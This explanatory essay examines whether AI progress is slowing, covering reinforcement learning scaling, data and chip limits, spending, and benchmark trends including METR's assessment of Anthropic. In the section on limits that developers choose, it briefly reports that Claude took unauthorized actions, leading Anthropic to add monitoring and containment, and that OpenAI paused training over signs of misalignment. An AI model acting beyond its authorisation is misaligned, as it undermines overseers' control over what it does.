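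To test the formula, the team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. The curve closely predicted the scores in the second half. In a comparison with four published recipes, ScaleRL had the highest estimated limit, at 61%. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points.

That limit depends heavily on the training method. One of the largest changes came from calculating the final layer more precisely, which raised the limit from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that adjust the parameters run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches can disrupt it. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, also raised the limit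 by a large margin.

Allowing 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the limit. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A much larger model had a much higher limit and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers these experiments, ranks model size as the choice with the most impact.

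Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached its limit. For example, letting some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model wastes less time, so the model learns faster, but this raises the model's limit only slightly. The methods for averaging losses across attempts and rescaling rewards also mainly affected speed.

These categories overlap. When the team reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the limit hardly changed, even when they restored the older loss function. Several of the choices apparently fix the same instabilities, so a recipe needs only some of them. Earlier recipes probably had lower limits at least partly because of flaws in the training, and their models could have learned more.

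The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. More compute in these experiments meant more passes through the same collection of about 53,000 problems, so a plateau is unsurprising. A company that adds harder problems or starts from a better base model gets a new curve. Khatri and colleagues also left RL for agents, which act over many steps, to future work. Their result is good evidence that a particular RL run levels off, but we can infer little from it about whether RL as a whole will.

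*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Its forecasts were highly reliable in maths up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and less so in coding and planning. The longest forecasts by Khatri and colleagues reached two to three times the fitted compute. Developers increase RL compute by much more than that between generations, more than tenfold from o1 to o3, so these forecasts are of little use for predicting how the next generation of models will perform.

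### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

The larger model's higher limit suggests that pretraining determines how far RL can go. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models come from their base models and never go beyond them.

Their test measures pass@k, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but a large k also counts problems the model can solve only rarely.

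Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model far more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and after RL it always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. RL has raised its score from 10% to 70% when it gets one attempt per problem. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all of them, and the RL model still solves 70.

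Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in several families of models, on maths, programming and visual reasoning problems. The RL models did better than the base models with one attempt but worse with many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning.

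This result is plausible because RL can only reward what the model has already produced. If successes on a problem are too rare to appear among 16 attempts, the model may never learn from them.

Some of the base models' advantage could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for programming problems, where an answer has to pass tests.

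A better objection is that the base model's limit need not stay fixed during training, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. Practice on easier problems can make a harder problem solvable once in 16 attempts, and RL can then start to learn from it. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise holds that RL with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum is a selection or ordering of problems that keeps giving the model ones it can learn from, which addresses the problem of attempts that all fail.

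The difference between reliability and ability also blurs in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task less than once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99% per step, the model succeeds about 82% of the time. It can now do a job it almost never finished before, even though RL might have taught it nothing new about any single step.

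The pass@k result is a good reason to expect RL to work better on better base models, but a much weaker reason to expect RL to stop producing useful new abilities, especially because developers have trained models with far more RL since the study came out in April 2025.

### What would more RL cost?

RL may also become too expensive before it reaches a technical limit. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

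The estimate comes from the same pair of o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute, so an equal gain from RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3. o3 also had roughly ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it.

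RL improves models so little for the compute it uses partly because it provides little feedback. The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* explains that pretraining scores the model's prediction of every token, while RL marks only the finished answer as right or wrong. An attempt of 10,000 tokens may therefore receive only one mark.

This hardly mattered while developers used very little compute for RL. In Ord's example, RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, and raising it tenfold increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Judging by a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI, its Grok 4 model had apparently reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute,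 and concluded that developers would soon be unable to scale up RL without greatly increasing total compute.

The evidence for the exchange rate is fairly thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale. All the RL training curves come from one company and one maths competition. GPT-5's advantage over o3 also fits the pattern, but only on the assumption that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. The rate can't apply to a base model, which couldn't make good use of a hundred times as many tokens without RL. Ord recognises this and suggests that RL's most important legacy may be making longer reasoning useful.

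Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also calls the data on RL scaling thin. It mainly replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, which is a good answer to the worry about permanently high running costs but doesn't show that the exchange rate is wrong.

The million-fold figure also assumes that developers keep using similar methods on similar base models. Khatri and colleagues found in their experiments that changing either one could raise the limit. Ord also wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That now looks too pessimistic, because OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly since then, but Ord could still be right about how much compute it takes to scale RL by itself.

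Scores from finished models show no levelling off so far. Epoch AI's *frontier ai capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL.

In a late-2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's came only in late 2025, and was also by a factor of about two. Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused it, as it had earlier at OpenAI. The data are sparse, but each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line before and after its speed-up.

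If that explanation is right, RL gave each company a lasting increase in its pace of improvement, and neither has sped up again. Logarithmic returns would also produce a straight line over time if developers multiplied their compute by the same factor each year. The line would flatten as soon as they could no longer do so, even if RL worked as well as ever.

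## Could data, chips, power or money run out first?

Steady progress needs the supply of text, chips, electricity and money to keep multiplying, and none of them can do that for long. Most warnings have been about running out of text, but a shortage of chips has held developers back first.

### When would the text run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much public text people have written and when developers will have used all of it. The paper multiplies the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page, which gives about 510 trillion tokens. Only 10% to 40% of web text seems worth training on after duplicates are removed. But developers can train on the same text several times, which the paper counts as having up to five times as much. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about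 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets of the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to the full stock of 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The full projection, which also allows for slower growth in compute, has a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Training on the whole stock at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

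Developers may run out of text sooner because they often overtrain, using a smaller model and more text than is compute-optimal so that the finished model is cheaper to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter would move the date to 2027, and using a hundred times as many would have moved it to 2025.

The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed that about half of this text was books, papers and other curated writing, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated text, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm. The 2028 date could change for similar reasons.

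Silicon Canals based an explainer on the supply estimate as recently as September 2026. Demand may have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, as its co-founder says, those models would each have trained on at most about 18 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, or about 40 trillion with fivefold overtraining. The 2.4-fold trend would put the largest training sets at roughly 60 to 90 trillion tokens by 2026. The total amount of public text therefore probably doesn't limit these models yet, although a shortage of good text on particular subjects may.

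Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep adding parameters while training on the same amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. With 300 trillion tokens and the 2022 constants, the Chinchilla formula levels off at a loss of about 1.73, only 0.04 above its floor. If the formula holds at that scale, more text could reduce the loss only slightly, but even that reduction might matter a lot for what models can do.

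### Can models learn more from the same text?

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text get worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to avoid this when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, too many passes over the text or too many parameters increased the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

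They partly fixed this with weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by shrinking the parameters throughout training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, loss kept falling as the models grew. The researchers also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This method, called an ensemble, helped more than making a single model larger, possibly because each model learns different features of the text.

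The best standard model had a loss of 3.75. Fitted curves suggest that an ensemble of unlimited models of unlimited size would approach a loss of 3.17, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. Nobody can train that ensemble, so 5.17 is an extrapolated limit. The best ensemble the team actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model did as well as it would with 2.09 times as much.

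These savings require a lot of compute. By a rough count from the paper's settings, training the five-model ensemble took about 50 times as much as the best standard run. Running the final model can take less compute than running an ensemble, because a single small model trained partly on text from an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

The largest experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, and the stock of public text is nearly 200,000 times larger. The team's curves predict that the saving persists at larger scales, but they are based on only four data sizes, the largest just eight times the smallest, and each point on the final curve is an extrapolation. The results are good evidence that standard pretraining wastes scarce text, but weak evidence for a fivefold saving at the frontier. Even a fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by only about two years at 2.4-fold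 annual growth.

Developers can also have models write new training text. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so a model trained on this text sees fewer rare patterns. If this is repeated for several rounds, the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text and varying the synthetic text both reduce the problem.

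Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. This approach may not carry over to ordinary writing, where errors are harder to detect.

Other sources of text look less useful. Using private messages and closed social platforms might delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would seriously compromise privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

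### Chips and electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, could be technically feasible by 2030, according to The Decoder. Electricity and chip production were the biggest obstacles. Epoch AI also considered the supply of text and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays in the calculations. It assumed runs of two to nine months and left open whether anyone would pay for them.

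Chips were already short by 2025. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier main GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that continuing the trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and reasoning was a cheaper way to improve its models. This probably explains part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve.

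Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Much of this growth was possible because the chip industry was already making nearly 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips. The thousandfold increase works out at about fivefold a year, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists 2.6-fold growth over the latest year. The two figures may not count the same chips, but we would expect growth to slow as the industry runs out of factory capacity to switch.

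Memory is one of the tightest constraints. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice what they use now, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency expects shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to continue, and has lowered its projection to allow for them. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and developers will not build all of them.

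The combined capacity of the 93 large AI sites the agency tracks has nevertheless risen about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. Completing all of them would bring the total to about 50 gigawatts, only three times as much. Connecting them could be slow. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as large data centres.

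Doubling electricity use in five years means growth of about 15% a year. Compute can grow much faster, because newer chips do more calculation with the same energy and companies can assign more of their chips to AI. Power shortages are therefore more likely to slow the growth of compute than to stop it.

### How long can spending keep multiplying?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Raffel puts OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, based on leaked documents.

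So far customers have paid for most of Anthropic's expansion. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, enough to keep pace with the spending if that growth lasts. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, more than 20 years' worth at its third-quarter rate.

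Chips seem scarcer than money now. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). Axios reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

Spending can't keep growing at this rate, even if every dollar continues to earn a good return. If Anthropic's spending of $40 billion a year quadrupled annually, it would reach $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, about 8% of the world's current economic output. Total AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The supply of savings, factories and construction crews doesn't quadruple each year, so investment would have to slow unless AI made the whole economy grow dramatically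 faster.

The slowdown could begin well before the money runs out, because large projects take longer. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argues that investors will pay for a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step takes about a year longer than the one before, because developers have to build things that they could rent or buy for the previous step.

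| What the investment requires | Cost | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

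On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implied. Spending growth has not slowed yet. OpenAI's spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, and has grown faster since.

Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, which can't continue indefinitely. A developer that waits a few months can start with better chips and methods, and a very long run delays all later work on the product. Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman estimated in 2025 that growth in training compute would fall from about fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once runs stopped getting longer.

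### What would slower growth do to progress?

Suppose an ability requires 1,000 times today's compute. Developers would reach it in five years if compute grew fourfold a year, and in ten if it grew twofold. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to METR's measure of the longest tasks AI agents can complete, timed by how long people take to do them. If the logarithm of task length rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, halving compute growth in 2028 would considerably delay the point at which agents can complete month-long tasks. Becker thinks financial limits may matter more than physical ones here. The proportional relationship is an assumption, and it might not hold if model design improves.

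Better methods would reduce the slowdown. If efficiency triples each year while compute quadruples, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute only doubled, effective compute would still grow sixfold, which is about 70% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. But slower growth in compute would also mean fewer experiments, as Epoch AI points out. If efficiency then only doubled each year, progress would fall to about 56% of the earlier pace. AI that improves its own methods without much extra hardware could reverse this slowdown, and Pachocki hopes for something close to that in 2027.

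### Limits that developers choose

Developers can also stop scaling while they still have the means to continue. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model acts on human values and intentions. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

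Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the original schedule. But Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its share prospectus in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though only the company decides when it ends.

Both leading companies had paused some training earlier in the year. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August while the company studied signs of misalignment. OpenAI's additional monitoring increased inference compute by about 20% for the systems it covered. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its training environments to add live monitoring and strengthen the barriers that contain its models. More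 than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, according to Fortune (2026).

During a pause in training the inputs stop growing, so flat results are not evidence that the method has reached its limit, and progress should resume when training does. A six-week pause would hardly show in Anthropic's published losses. Even at the fastest recent rate of improvement, about 0.043 a year, loss would fall by only 0.005 in that time. A pause of a year or more could look just like a plateau on a chart of loss against time, but a chart of loss against compute would simply have no new points.

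## Have measured abilities stopped improving?

Language models' measured abilities are still improving, and on most broad measures the improvement has sped up. Single benchmarks show this poorly because models soon reach the top score.

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI put the best score at 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 24% with it. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The score can rise only six more points, so it will be nearly flat next year however much the models improve. Scores near the bottom are misleading too. Todd notes that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and says his forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated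 this.

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark and a harder one replaces it, the trend line breaks because the two sets of scores aren't comparable. A chart in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* shows steep progress on each of many such tests but no way to combine them into one trend. A high score may also say little about how useful a model is outside the test. By 2018, language models outscored people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

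### Comparing models across different tests

A composite index puts models that took different tests on one scale. For its maths index, Epoch AI uses this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values that best match all the recorded answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. On both scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

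The table shows what the formula gives for two questions with a = 1.

| Model's ability (θ) | Easy question (b = 0) | Hard question (b = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

A rise in ability from 4 to 5 is as large as a rise from 0 to 1, but it barely changes the score on the easy question. An index that includes both the easy and the harder question measures both gains, as long as some models have answered both. The program needs those models' answers to work out how much harder one question is than the other.

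The result still depends on which tests the index includes. Anthropic's version, AECI, doesn't always match Epoch AI's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found no clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and agent tasks, while maths has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index. Index points also have no everyday meaning, so nobody can say what work a model scoring 160 can do that a model scoring 150 can't.

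METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems that experts get eight hours to work on, and timed skilled people on them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

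The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand the model a five-hour job.

METR's time-horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every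 task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon doubles and the trend stays the same. The trend would be wrong if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

The time-horizon measure can also reach its limit. METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of test data. Joel Becker of METR, quoted in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, said his colleagues were "increasingly nervous" about the figures they publish, and tasks hard enough to test the best models are increasingly difficult to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues again warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

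### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the maths index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged eight kinds of curve by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

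Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all sped up relative to a single straight line through the data since 2023. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The change is especially large for the time horizon, because a straight line on its logarithmic scale already means exponential growth.

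Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress moved to a new steady pace or was still speeding up.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and maths, where a program can check the answers, and progress on other work may not have sped up.

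Most of the eight curves can describe only steady or accelerating progress, so the test was better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. Even so, the best fit for WeirdML, the slowest of the four measures, was a rising straight line, not a plateau.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Public scores leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes them. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and was unpaid, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, records of efficiency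 gains and staff surveys.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

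METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5 because METR's adds newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

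Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. As nostalgebraist has pointed out, the gap could also arise because OpenAI sped up earlier, so the industry's earlier pace was already fast. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means progress has not slowed.

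METR had figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. If returns to compute are logarithmic, a company that had been increasing its compute fourfold a year would have to increase it sixteenfold a year to make progress twice as fast through compute alone. Steady growth in compute could still have produced much of the progress, but something else must explain the speed-up.

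METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers very little weight. Staff answered with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

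METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about these bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only 12 months, so it doesn't rule out the limits on chips and money that could slow progress around 2030.

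Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

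The doubling may also apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR may be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work has been slower. METR also has evidence that it may be understating the acceleration, since AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

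Anthropic's pretraining losses have shown a similar speed-up since April 2026. Losses don't depend on which tasks are easy to grade, so this makes it less likely that the faster progress is just a quirk of the index. The check is only partial, because it covers a shorter period and one part of training.

### Ceilings on particular tasks

A rising index can hide tasks on which models have stopped improving. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks by asking what score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute if later training is done well. They used six benchmarks and about 7,000 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

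Many developers start from the same base model and train it further in different ways, so models with equal pretraining compute can have very different scores. For each benchmark, the team fitted a curve that about 98% of the models should fall on or below. They didn't use the single best score because freak results are common. The fitting program penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the top of the data. The curve has this form:

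score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, and β controls how fast the score rises with it. The score starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L.

The team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods to see whether the curves moved over time. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. If nothing has changed, about 2% of the newer models should score above the old curve. A much larger share would mean that developers have learned to get more out of the same compute.

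The curves barely moved on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR. These cover science questions, academic knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. The curve for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, kept rising, and the curve for IFEval, a test of following instructions, moved somewhat. The pattern largely held when the team tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026.

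In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Base models, which have had no later training, were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in maths. Later training can probably improve a small model's reasoning more easily than it can supply thousands of missing facts.

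Some of the improvement in maths may still come from scale, because developers now train small models on much more text. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, while training it on 15 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^24. In the newer data, the maths limit rose mainly among models trained with a lot of compute.

Leaked test questions could also raise maths scores. Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models on the 2025 AIME competition and an older maths test, to see whether models released after the competition did suspiciously well on it. They found no clear sign of this but could not rule out a small effect.

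These curves show limits for a given amount of compute, using the methods that developers of open models had tried. A new method could raise them. The MMLU-Pro result also supports scaling, since the larger models' lead there means that size still gives a benefit that better later training has not replaced.

### Open problems and missed forecasts

A small model scores 94% on MATH Level 5, close to the maximum, but mathematics includes much harder problems. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The problem, Navier–Stokes, asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

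Older maths benchmarks could not have shown this ability, because they used problems whose answers were already known. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems of that kind and having new insights. However, the number of problems solved is a poor measure of the rate of progress, because problems vary hugely in difficulty and the count leaves out failures.

Almost nobody predicted these results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

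In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
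| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

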